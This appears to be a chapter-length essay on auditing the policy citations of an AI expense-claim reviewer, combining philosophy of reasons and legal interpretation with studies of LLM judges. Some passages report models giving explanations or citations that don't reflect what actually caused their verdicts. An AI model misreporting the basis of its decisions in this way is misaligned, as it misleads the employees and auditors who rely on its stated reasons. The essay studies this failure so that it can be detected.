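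Even if E3 really affects the verdict, the model may not have applied it as a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general problem with an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he drops his tea, and scalds his leg. Seeing Sylvia caused his belief that his leg hurts, but it is not his reason for believing it. Similarly, E3 might make refusals more likely just because it adds another negative sentence to the policy.

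Editing the condition is a good way to check for this. In a case where no company bicycle was available, the auditor could change E3 to read "E2 does not apply if a company bicycle was available". The entry keeps its negative wording but no longer cancels the late-night exception. If the model refuses as often as it did with the original E3, it probably wasn't applying the shuttle condition. If refusals fall to about the level they reached when the auditor deleted E3, they probably depended on that condition.

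### When two entries each suffice

The deletion test can fail completely when the policy contains two grounds that are each enough for the same verdict. Suppose the employee writes on her claim that she took the taxi because she finds the shuttle uncomfortable. E5 now clearly rules out payment because the taxi was a personal convenience, and E1 and E3 rule it out as well. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers.

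| Policy given to the model | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| All five entries | 19 |
| Without E3 | 18 |
| Without E5 | 19 |
| Without E3 and E5 | 4 |

Deleting E3 and E5 together gives a score of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the two entries jointly have a large effect on the verdict. When each is deleted alone, E3 scores 0.05 and E5 scores 0. An auditor who tested the entries only one at a time would miss this joint effect and conclude that the model had relied on neither entry and that its citation of E3 was false.

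Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle, where either the corner legs or the middle leg alone could hold the table up. The table would stay standing if either support were removed, but that doesn't prove the removed support was bearing no weight.

In such cases, Kevin McCain's 2012 account of basing tests a set of reasons as a group. Roughly, one of his conditions is that the belief must remain if the group stays in place and all the belief's other direct causes are removed. For the taxi claim, this means keeping the entries the model cited and deleting any rival grounds. The row without E5 is a test of this kind, and the 19 refusals show that E1 and E3 are enough to produce the verdict when E5 is absent.

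An entry can be enough to produce a refusal without the model having used it. The model may have refused because of E3 alone, with E5 as a backup that had an effect only once E3 was gone, or it may have used both entries from the start. We can't tell from the deletions which happened, because the table would look the same either way. Marshall Swain proposed that some backup reasons should count as part of the basis for a belief, partly so that his account would agree with Lehrer about the lawyer. An employee who wants to know what caused the refusal would have good grounds to disagree with Swain.

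Group tests also take more runs. With five entries, there are 5 single deletions and 10 pairs. At 20 runs each, plus 20 with the full policy, an auditor needs 320 runs for one claim. This may be reasonable for a disputed refusal of several hundred pounds, but not for every taxi claim. The auditor can use fewer runs by deleting the cited entries one at a time, then testing in combination only those entries that could independently support the verdict. On the taxi claim, the auditor can identify these by reading the policy.

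### From one entry to the whole document

The backup cause may also be outside the policy. If training has made the model strongly inclined to refuse claims for late taxis, it may refuse them whichever entries the auditor deletes. To detect this, the auditor can remove the whole policy, ask the model whether a company should pay the fare, and compare its answers with and without the policy.

In *Alignment Inertia* (eBay, September 2026), Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei used this approach on content moderation. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 500 health claims and 500 social-media posts. Each model first decided, without any policy, whether to remove or allow each item. The researchers then gave it a stricter or looser policy and measured how many decisions changed in what they call the conflicting cases, meaning items the model had allowed before seeing the stricter policy or removed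 before seeing the looser one. The case counts in the table are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Model and material | Changed under the stricter policy | Changed under the looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, health claims | 10.2% of 343 | 69.4% of 157 |
| Mistral, health claims | 67.4% of 190 | 80.0% of 310 |
| Llama, hate speech | 48.0% of 127 | 50.9% of 373 |
| Mistral, hate speech | 58.1% of 86 | 73.4% of 414 |

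The 10.2% figure understates how closely Llama followed the stricter health policy, because the 343 cases include claims that the dataset labels as true, which the stricter policy also allows. The rates for each label imply that these claims made up about three-fifths of the cases, and a model that followed the policy perfectly would not have changed its decisions on them. Llama changed 17.2% of its decisions on claims labelled false, which the policy required it to remove, and 16.1% on claims labelled as a mixture of true and false. It still kept about five out of six decisions that the policy should have reversed.

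The looser policy has the opposite problem. It permitted unproven claims but still required the model to remove false ones. But Llama allowed 60.9% of the false claims it had previously removed, and the study counts these changes as successes. The model clearly responded to the policy, but perhaps more to its lenient tone than to its distinction between unproven and false claims. A model that reviews expense claims could make the same mistake by approving more claims of every kind after the company adds one generous exception.

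Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights on examples of the new policy, did not reliably help. Llama's rate on the stricter health policy rose from 10.2% to 45.2%, but its rate on the stricter hate-speech policy fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. Much of this fall, which Barreto and colleagues describe as a loss of control, was an improvement by their own labels. The hate-speech policy permits posts that are neither hateful nor offensive, but it led Llama to remove 37.4% of the previously allowed posts of this kind before fine-tuning and 5.1% afterwards.

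Both models are small, and Mistral's very different result on the same health policy shows that results can vary greatly between models. The tests on invented rules offer some indirect evidence about larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly have learned the right answers under the fictional spacecraft statute during training, so its nearly perfect April results must have depended heavily on the text in the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored lower on policies with invented concepts, which suggests that familiar concepts had been helping it, although those policies were also slightly longer.

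A company can run the comparison on its own model. The most useful claims are those where the policy requires an unusual answer, because a model that answers out of habit will get them wrong. For example, if the company normally paid for late taxis, it could test a version of the policy in which E2 covers journeys starting before 07:00 and see whether the model starts refusing claims for journeys at 22:40 when no shuttle is running. A correct refusal under a familiar rule reveals much less, because habit and the policy lead to the same verdict.

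A model can also rely on other material in the prompt instead of the policy. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models that read text but return a choice and probabilities instead of written answers. The models had to identify which of Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, if any, a sentence broke. In one setting, each model saw five similar past decisions and chose either one of the policies named in them or no violation. One model, Jev, was right 50.9% of the time without the written text of those policies and 50.8% with it. The other, Laya, scored 22.6% in both cases.

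Past decisions had a much larger effect. When Jev had all the written policies and could choose any of them, adding the five decisions raised its accuracy from 29.4% to 51.6%. The written text may still have mattered, since individual verdicts may have changed while the total stayed the same, and the policy names already gave the models some information. On Reddit rules, adding the written text made Laya much less likely to report violations. But a company that shows its model past expense claims alongside the policy should test what happens when it removes those claims, because the model might be copying last month's refusals while citing E3.

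There may also be instructions that the auditor can't see. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that model developers can give their own instructions priority over a customer's, so a policy added to the prompt may rank below them. Barreto and colleagues chose models they could run themselves because, with a closed model, they couldn't have distinguished a hidden instruction from a habit learned in training. An auditor of a commercial service can measure how much the verdict depends on the policy, but may not be able to find out what else it depends on.

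### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. For the taxi claim, a model might write, "The journey began at 22:40, so E2 lifts the ban. A shuttle was running, so E3 cancels E2." This reasoning can influence the verdict, but it may not show the whole cause, because the rest of the prompt can also influence the verdict, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

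Wallat and colleagues note that earlier research found models depended heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks, but for others mostly produced it to fit an answer they would have given anyway. Readers can't tell which happened from the text alone, and OpenAI's warning about gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning also applies here.

An auditor who can edit the reasoning can test whether it affects the verdict. In the taxi example, the auditor changes "A shuttle was running" to "No shuttle was running" and has the model continue from the edited sentence. If the verdict is now usually to pay, it depends on the written reasoning. If the verdict is still to refuse, the reasoning may have had no effect, or the edit may have failed because it contradicts the claim record. Changing the record to match the edit wouldn't solve this, because the new record could change the verdict by itself. The auditor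 would do better to try several edits, including some that the record can't contradict, such as a different judgment about whether the fare was reasonable.

Explanations written after the verdict have no such influence on it. In *Faithful Serum*, a 2026 paper from the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf tested such explanations with counterfactuals, altering the input to see what a decision depends on. The explanations often failed to reflect the evidence the model had relied on. The researchers then estimated which tokens had mattered to the decision and adjusted the model's attention, which is how it weighs different parts of its input, while it wrote the explanation. This made the explanations significantly more faithful across several models and benchmarks, without further training. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a company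 that only sends claims to a commercial service can't use it.

Other results are more encouraging about reasoning that comes before the verdict. In the rule-deletion experiment on Qwen3-4B, the verdict more often changed as it should when the model wrote out its reasoning. This suggests that the reasoning made the model's verdicts depend more on the rules it received. The experiment didn't test whether the reasoning included every influence on the verdict.

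Suppose an auditor submits the sales employee's claim 20 times as it stands and 20 times with her department changed to engineering. The model refuses 17 times for sales and 9 times for engineering. Every refusal cites E1 and E3, and none of the reasoning mentions a department. When the auditor deletes E3, refusals almost disappear for both departments. E3 was therefore among the causes of the refusals, so premise 3 holds and the citation is faithful but incomplete. Being in sales rather than engineering also raised the employee's chance of a refusal from 45% to 85%, and the auditor could discover this only by changing the department.

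## Whether the document settles the case

Suppose the model refuses the 22:40 taxi claim, citing E1 and E3, and the audit finds nothing wrong. The model overlooked no exception, the auditor's deletions show that those two entries led to the refusal, and the employee's department had no effect. She can still object that E4 would have justified paying her just as well. If she is right, the policy permits either verdict, and premise 4 fails.

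A document is *determinate* on a case if competent readers who apply all of it can reach only one verdict. The same document can settle one case and leave another open. If an employee claims for a taxi home from the dentist at noon, E1 forbids payment and no other entry supports paying, so the policy requires a refusal. The airport taxi is harder because the words "reasonable" and "available" may not clearly fit the facts, and because E1 and E4 conflict and no entry ranks them. Someone also has to apply the entries to the facts, and adding another entry cannot do this.

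### "Reasonable" and "available"

So far we have assumed that a shuttle that was running was also available. But suppose the client's plane landed at 23:00 and the next shuttle left at 23:15. One manager could say a shuttle was available because employees could board one that night, while another could say none was available to someone who had to reach the airport by 23:00. On the second reading, E3 doesn't apply, so E2 lifts the taxi ban and E4 supports paying any reasonable fare.

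In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example of this problem, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of debatable cases". Cases in the penumbra share some features with the standard case and lack others, so whoever applies the rule to them has to make a decision that the rule doesn't dictate.

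In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart calls this feature of rules *open texture* and argues that no drafter could remove it. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and until an unforeseen case arises they haven't decided what they want to happen in it. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars and buses, but may never have weighed quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. Similarly, whoever wrote E3 presumably wanted employees to use a shuttle the company was already paying for, but that aim doesn't settle how long a client should have to wait.

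"Reasonable" is vague on purpose. Hart describes such standards as a way to regulate matters that vary too much for specific rules. The extremes are still clear, since hardly anyone would call a £900 helicopter ride a reasonable way to get to a client meeting. Hart also discusses a similar standard, the "fair rate" that a law may require an industry to charge. He writes that the difficult cases have no uniquely correct answer, only reasonable compromises between conflicting interests.

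Even the core may be less secure than Hart thought. His critic Lon Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but probably no one meant the rule to keep it out. Schauer explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) that Fuller used the example to argue that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself.

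A taxi that takes an injured colleague to hospital at 15:00 raises the same problem for E1. The wording of E1 rules out the fare, yet most managers would want to pay it. Someone who trusts plain wording would say that E1 settles the claim and that the company should waive or rewrite the entry. Someone who agrees with Fuller could say that E1, read for its purpose, never applied to this fare. An auditor can't tell from the five entries which approach to take, so the company should state whether its reviewers may depart from the plain wording.

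### Two entries that conflict

Suppose a shuttle left every ten minutes and everyone agrees the fare was reasonable. The wording is no longer in doubt, but E1 and E3 still forbid the payment that E4 grants.

The common legal practice of letting the more specific rule prevail over the more general one doesn't help here, because E1 is more specific about the kind of cost and E4 about its purpose. Neither class of costs contains the other, since many taxi fares have nothing to do with clients and many client costs aren't taxi fares.

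*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes another legal principle, under which neither of two truly contradictory provisions takes effect. If neither E1 nor E4 took effect for this claim, no entry would forbid or grant the fare, and the policy has no default for costs that no entry covers.

Courts have many such principles, called canons of interpretation. Llewellyn (1950), in *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision*, arranged them in opposing pairs. According to one canon, a statute cannot go beyond its text. According to its opposite, courts may go beyond the text to carry out the statute's purpose. The first supports refusing to pay for the taxi, because E1 has no exception for clients, while the second supports paying if the policy's purpose is to let employees do their jobs without losing money. Anyone who relies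 on one canon therefore needs a reason for not using its opposite. Llewellyn found the same freedom in the use of past decisions, and wrote of "conflicting correct ways" to read a single case.

### From the entries to the facts

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, Achilles offers a proof with two premises, A and B, and a conclusion, Z. The Tortoise accepts both premises but not the conclusion, and has Achilles write down a further premise, C, which states that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but won't accept Z until Achilles adds D, which states that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The list never ends, because however many premises Achilles adds, someone still has to draw the conclusion from them.

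The company would have the same trouble if the employee demanded an entry for every step of the refusal. It could add "If E1 applies and E3 cancels E2, refuse the claim", but someone would still have to recognise that her claim meets this condition. The program that runs the rules does this in a rule engine, and the trained network does it in a language model. Neither can appear in a list of cited entries because neither is an entry.

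Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a pupil who is taught to continue a series by adding 2. He does this correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, and thinks he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain what "add 2" means, but the pupil can misapply the explanation too. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* makes this point about the canons of interpretation, which are themselves general rules in general words and "cannot, any more than other rules, provide for their own interpretation".

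Worked examples don't avoid the problem, although OpenAI's guide sensibly recommends including a few. Hart imagines a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The son can't tell from this alone whether it matters that his father used his left hand or put the hat under the seat. If the expenses policy included the example "We paid £45 for a taxi to a client's hotel at 23:00", the model would have to work out whether the price, the hour or the client mattered.

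This difficulty arises in every case, even the noon taxi from the dentist, which nobody disagrees about. So it alone can't make a case doubtful. Wittgenstein himself held that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this in how they follow it. People with the same training mostly apply a rule in the same way. The policy therefore settles a case only among readers who share a practice of applying it. The company can remove the conflict between E1 and E4 by redrafting the policy, but it has to test its model to find out whether the model applies "available" as its managers do.

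### What a citation can't justify

If E1 and E3 together support refusing the fare exactly as strongly as E4 supports paying it, the employee could reason as follows.

1. A citation justifies choosing one verdict over another only if the document supports the chosen verdict more strongly.
2. This policy supports both verdicts equally.
3. So citing E1 and E3 doesn't justify refusing her claim rather than paying it.

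The citation would still show that the policy permitted refusal. But something other than the strength of the policy's support must have decided between refusal and payment, perhaps a habit from training or the order of the entries in the prompt. The company could toss a coin for every such claim, then cite E1 and E3 for the refusals and E4 for the payments. An auditor who checked only whether the cited entries supported each verdict would find nothing wrong.

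Hart thought such cases were the exception. He warned against becoming preoccupied with the penumbra, and he held that settled rules guide officials and private people through most of what they do. A rule that ends with "unless ..." is still a rule, even if nobody can list all its exceptions. Most expense claims are probably as easy to decide as the dentist's taxi.

The claims that reach an auditor may be harder to settle than most, because people mostly contest verdicts they think they can overturn. Suppose the policy leaves 30 of 1,000 claims unsettled. If employees contest half of those and 2% of the rest, the auditor receives about 15 unsettled claims and 19 settled ones. The policy would settle 97% of all claims, but only about 56% of the contested ones.

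A company can also narrow the range of permissible verdicts by ranking its entries, as the US Constitution ranks federal law above state law, or by deciding one airport taxi claim and treating the decision as a precedent. Llewellyn found that precedents can be read in more than one way, but *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* points out that English courts have still built a large body of rules from them, many as determinate as any statute. The ranking or precedent helps an auditor only if it is in the text that the model received and can cite. If managers have always paid for airport taxis but nobody has written this down, the auditor can't find that practice in the entries.

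Even where the policy leaves a choice, an auditor can review how the model made it. Hart wrote that a decision in the penumbra is in effect a choice, but need not be arbitrary or irrational. The auditor can check whether the model identified the conflict, gave a good reason for its choice, and treats similar claims alike. "Refuse, citing E1 and E3" doesn't help with this, because it implies that the policy left no choice. A more useful output would add that E1 and E4 conflict, and that E1 should prevail because a free shuttle would have served the same purpose. The company could also allow a third verdict, "unsettled", and send those claims to a manager. This kind of review can show the employee that the refusal was reasonable, but not that the policy required it.

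The company can't avoid the question by making the model's verdicts final. Hart compares a game before and after the players appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings then stand even when they are mistaken, but the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer still has a duty to apply it. In a different game, the score could be whatever the scorer chose, so no ruling could be wrong. If the company handled expenses that way, an auditor would have nothing to compare the verdicts with.

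### The opposite-verdict test

An auditor can look for unsettled cases by having the model argue against its own verdict.

1. The model judges the claim and cites entries as usual.
2. In a new session, the model receives the same policy and facts and writes the best defence it can of the other verdict, citing only entries in the policy. It may answer that there is no defence.
3. An auditor who doesn't know which verdict came first compares the two defences. For each one, the auditor checks the citations and facts, whether it answers the entries cited on the other side, and whether it needs an assumption that the policy doesn't contain.

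| Claim | Defence of refusing | Defence of paying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi home from the dentist at noon | E1 | None, unless the model invents a client | The policy requires refusal |
| Taxi to meet a client at 22:40, with a shuttle every ten minutes | E1 and E3 | E4 | Unsettled until the company ranks E1 and E4 |
| The same taxi, but the next shuttle would arrive too late | E1 and E3, if any shuttle that night counts | E2 and E4, if the shuttle had to arrive in time | Unsettled until the company defines "available" |

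How the two defences compare matters more than whether a second one exists, because language models can write a plausible case for almost anything. A fluent argument for the weaker side might persuade an auditor that a settled case is open. The model might also miss a defence that a good lawyer would find. The company can estimate both kinds of error by running the test on claims that its managers agree are settled and on claims that they agree are open.

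### Judging models that disagree

A large experiment produced opposing defences of this kind without asking for them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 410,000 requests that set one value against another. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The measure of disagreement on a request was the larger of two standard deviations:

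D = max(SD of ratings on value 1, SD of ratings on value 2)

The researchers then tested whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. Three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the complete document. Across 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the answers, or 72% on average. Judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

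κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the document, not from oversights. They give three examples.

| Answer being judged | Why one judge found it compliant | Why another did not |
|---|---|---|
| A home-school science curriculum that omits evolution and climate change, as the parent asked | o3: it contains no falsehoods | Claude: leaving out established theories breaches the principle of factual accuracy |
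| A simplified example of how a bank assesses loans | Claude: it is educational and reveals nothing proprietary | o3: it gives financial advice without a disclaimer |
| A refusal to rewrite a great-grandmother's Holocaust account in slang and emojis | Gemini: the model may push back in the user's interest | Claude: users may have their own material transformed |

Each judge could cite a principle in the same document, so an auditor who saw only one of the two opinions might well accept it. The disagreement would probably be smaller on ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the test requests to force conflicts. A panel of people judging the same answers would help show how much of the disagreement comes from the document and how much from the models.

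The experiment also offers a way to find gaps in a document before anyone disputes a verdict. On requests where the OpenAI models' answers differed most, a majority of the judges flagged all five answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the answers were most alike. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of conflicts that make full compliance very hard, such as the conflict between the instruction to assume a user's best intentions and the restrictions on risky information. But the 9.7% figure depends heavily on how many judges must flag the answers, and it rises to 49.4% if a flag from any one judge is enough.

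A document can leave room for choice even when its principles don't conflict. When a user in a dangerous place asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Only some of them also suggested safer ways to stay protected, but the judges found all of the answers compliant.

### Narrowing the range with better wording

He et al. measured disagreement on each of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They asked five openly available models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. At least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations on 20 of the rules, and in over 85% on two. One of those two requires a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality". Many of the conversations probably had nothing to do with equality, so the models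 may have disagreed about whether the rule applied at all.

To measure how evenly the judges split, He and colleagues used entropy. If p(y) is the share of judges who return verdict y, then

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

With five judges, H is 0 when they all agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers then told the judges how to interpret the rules, using twelve strategies based on legal canons. Some strategies kept closely to a rule's wording and others read it broadly, and this difference could lead the same model to opposite verdicts on the same response. When all five judges used the same strategy, they usually disagreed less than they did with no instruction, although for some rules only a few strategies helped. So a canon can be useful despite Llewellyn's objection, provided the company chooses it in advance. The expenses policy could state,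 for example, that reviewers must read exceptions narrowly.

Rewriting a rule reduced disagreement even more. He and colleagues had one model judge using each of the twelve strategies in turn, and had another model redraft the five rules on which the verdicts varied most. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required only that it "not promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027 on 5,000 conversations set aside for testing.

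Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, so much of the new agreement may have come from the new rule requiring less. The company could also increase agreement by replacing "reasonable costs" with "costs of up to £40". Reviewers would almost always agree, but the company would be deciding cases before it knew their details, or, in Hart's words, "in advance, but also in the dark". It would have to refuse a £41 fare that everyone thought sensible.

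Adding definitions is a milder remedy, and it may not change the verdicts much. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight moderation systems and general-purpose models on 300 social-media posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Such words can express pride or contempt, depending on the speaker and setting. One policy they examined prohibits content that "demeans or dehumanizes people". Read faithfully, it shouldn't cover reclaimed uses, but it doesn't mention them. When they added explicit definitions to the prompt, the models changed their justifications more than their decisions. If a model began to quote a new definition of "available", an auditor would therefore still need to check whether it was deciding shuttle cases differently.

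### A test on broad financial principles

Some documents rely on open-ended standards throughout. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and its Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. In *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, Sarkar (2026) tested automated judges on these two standards with Principle-Bench, a set of 168 synthetic promotions for cryptoassets. The set contains 100 ordinary scenarios, 30 paraphrases, 28 scenarios with misleading phrases added, and 10 that are borderline between compliance and breach.

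The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, the general model that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard is based on. On ordinary scenarios, its accuracy was 0.96 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.74 for the Consumer Duty. Kimi K2.6, a second judge from another model family, agreed closely with the main judge on the first principle (a kappa of 0.85) but much less on the second (0.49). These results are consistent with vaguer standards causing more disagreement, but two principles are too few to show that they do.

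Sarkar then had compliant-sounding statements, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", inserted into promotions that broke the rules. Accuracy on the Consumer Duty fell from 0.74 to 0.27, while accuracy on the other principle was still 0.92. The judge counted the added statements in the firm's favor. Agreement between the two judges on the Consumer Duty was now little better than chance (0.16). Sarkar concludes that the fault lies in the model, not in the test scenarios. That may be right, but low agreement alone doesn't show which judge was wrong, or whether the answer key was right.

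The answer key is the weakest part of the study. Sarkar was the only labeller. The main judge, gpt-oss-120b, also generated the scenarios, and the target verdict it was given for each one counted as the correct verdict. Sarkar publicly fixed the scoring criteria before labelling anything, but no outside expert checked the labels. Because the standards are so open to interpretation, the accuracy of 0.74 measures agreement with one person's reading.

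The samples are also small. The score of 0.27 matches 4 correct verdicts out of 15, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.11 to 0.52. The fall is too large to be explained by chance, but its size is uncertain. Sarkar also left out the 7% to 16% of ordinary scenarios on which the judge returned output that the software couldn't read.

Sarkar proposes another kind of assessor, called CECA, whose reasons an auditor can calculate exactly. People first write short example phrases, or exemplars, of good and bad practice on topics such as fees and the customer's ability to bear losses. An embedding model converts the promotion and the exemplars into lists of numbers, so that the program can measure how similar they are. For each topic it computes

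ρ = σ(average similarity to good exemplars − average similarity to bad exemplars)

The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A weighted average of the topic scores gives an overall score, and a further adjustment, fitted on 20 scenarios, turns this into an estimated probability of compliance, s. The contribution of an exemplar e is

Δ = s − s without e

This is the same deletion test, but a formula gives the result, so it needs no repeated runs and has no sampling error. A regulator can see which exemplar counted most and what the score would be without it.

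Sarkar presents the method as an auditable alternative to an opaque judge. An auditor could trace every verdict exactly to its exemplars, but about half of the verdicts on ordinary scenarios were wrong. Accuracy was 0.50 with each of the three embedding models and 0.52 to 0.54 with a simpler version that counts keywords. An assessor that gave every promotion the same verdict would also score 0.50 if half of them complied. Individual exemplars rarely had much effect. In the keyword version, removing the most influential one moved the score by 0.018 on average and reversed the verdict in 4% of cases.

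## What an auditor can learn by checking

An auditor who checked only the arithmetic of Sarkar's exemplar method would have approved all its verdicts, right and wrong. Premise 5 therefore requires not only access to the reasons but also a check that gives different results for good and bad verdicts, and someone to carry it out carefully. If the employee appeals against the refusal of her 22:40 taxi, the easiest check is to run the claim again.

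### Running the claim again

A verdict is *stable* if repeated runs on the same document and case give the same verdict and the same reasons. A model can give the same verdict for different reasons, as in these invented results from 20 runs of the taxi claim.

| Output | Runs |
|---|---|
| Refuse, citing E1 and E3 | 11 |
| Refuse, citing E1 | 6 |
| Refuse, citing E5 | 3 |

The model refuses every time, but its most common set of citations appears in only 55% of the runs. The employee sees just one run. If her letter cites E5, she may prove that the taxi was not for personal convenience, win her appeal on that point, and then receive a second refusal that cites E1 and E3.

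*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement in simulated human-resources work. The January study came from Workday, which sells HR software, but it did not test the company's products. One application turned feedback about an employee into a performance review, and the other turned a work history into a "career vision statement". Four models wrote 320 of these texts from invented profiles. The same four models then judged the texts by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review had at most 200 words or a constructive tone, with a brief justification for each answer. Each judge evaluated each text 90 times, always choosing the most probable next token.

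The judges almost always repeated their verdicts. Average agreement ranged from 99.3% to 99.99%, depending on the application and the type of question.

To compare the justifications, Shergadwala first used software to extract the core of each one. For a word limit this was the number, for specific content it was the quoted words, and for most other questions it was the whole statement without punctuation and filler words. Using an embedding model, a clustering program then grouped the extracts that were almost identical. If C is the largest group and N is the number of runs, reasoning stability is

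R = |C| / N × 100

Shergadwala calculated this separately for each judge, text and question before averaging, so differences between judges do not lower the score.

| Type of question | Example | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words | Is the review at most 200 words long? | 19% for reviews, 30% for vision statements |
| Subjective qualities | Is the vision statement action-oriented? | 35% to 83% |
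| Finding particular items | Does the review include at least two project examples? | Above 90% |

A judge's most common word count appeared in only 19% of its runs, or about 17 of 90. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another. Both numbers are below 200, so the verdict would be the same, but an auditor could not trust the recorded count. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code. In the expenses case, a program can compare 22:40 with 22:00.

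The scores for subjective qualities are harder to interpret. Shergadwala made the clustering strict enough to separate 155 from 156 and applied the same threshold to prose, so two justifications that made the same point in different words could land in different groups. The evidence itself also varied. A judge might cite the verb "transform" in one run and "lead" in another to show that a statement was action-oriented. Both examples could be good, so this instability is less worrying than an invented word count.

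These judges answered rubric questions and did not cite entries in a document. Shergadwala also excluded conditional rules, because the finished text alone doesn't show whether the writer ignored a rule or the rule's condition was false. The study therefore includes nothing like the chain from E1 to E3. Choosing among five identifiers is more like finding a particular item than counting words, so citations to the expenses policy may be fairly stable. A rationale about whether a fare was "reasonable" is closer to the subjective questions. The four judges, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, are old, so a company would have to measure its own model.

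Even a perfectly stable refusal could be wrong. Shergadwala did not measure accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 repeated its errors on the spacecraft rules in every rerun. An auditor can learn more from instability. If the model approved the taxi fare in 8 of 20 runs, its refusal to reimburse the employee depended partly on chance, and an auditor could object to that without knowing which verdict was right. If only the citations vary, several entries may each be enough for the refusal, or the citations may have little to do with its cause. The deletion test can help distinguish these explanations.

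If the software produces exactly the same text each time, an auditor learns no more from 20 runs than from one. A better test is to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the entries or the phrasing of the claim, and see whether the verdict and citations stay the same.

### The records a rerun needs

An auditor can repeat the original run only if the company kept everything that went into it.

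| What to record | What the auditor risks without it |
|---|---|
| The exact policy text and its version | Checking the citations against wording the model never received |
| The claim as the model received it, with any attachments and past decisions | Not knowing whether the model had the shuttle timetable |
| The whole prompt, including the order of its parts | Testing a judge with different instructions |
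| The model's version and the date of use | Testing a different model |
| The settings, such as randomness and reasoning effort | Mistaking an effect of the settings for a change in the model's judgment |
| The complete output, before other software edits it | Missing a citation that a later program removed or corrected |

The documentation scheme by Chehbouni and colleagues covers most of these items, including the date, which matters because a hosted model can change while keeping the same name. They also ask users of proprietary models to state whether they offer an open-source alternative and how they calculate the final score.

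If the provider has replaced a model, recording the date does not make the old one available again. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, an assistant the researchers built to answer dermatology questions and cite medical texts. For their study with physicians, they used a model whose weights anyone can download, partly because they think a clinic must be able to keep the version it uses from changing. An expenses department could do the same, though it might have to accept a less capable model.

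If the original model is gone, the auditor can still compare the cited entries with the saved policy and the facts, and look for entries the model left out. But the auditor can no longer delete E3 and see what that model does. Poor records therefore weaken the check on premise 3 the most, because that premise concerns the cause of the verdict.

### How much a passed check is worth

Suppose the records are complete and the refusal passes the auditor's check. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the verdict is right, given that it passed:

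P(right | pass) = P(pass | right) · P(right) / [P(pass | right) · P(right) + P(pass | wrong) · P(wrong)]

In this invented example, 900 of the company's 1,000 verdicts are right and 100 are wrong. A lenient check and a strict check both pass 95% of the right verdicts, but the lenient check passes 60% of the wrong ones and the strict check passes 10%.

| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
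| Right verdicts that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong verdicts that pass | 60 | 10 |
| Chance that a passed verdict is right | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| Chance that a failed verdict is right | 52.9% | 33.3% |

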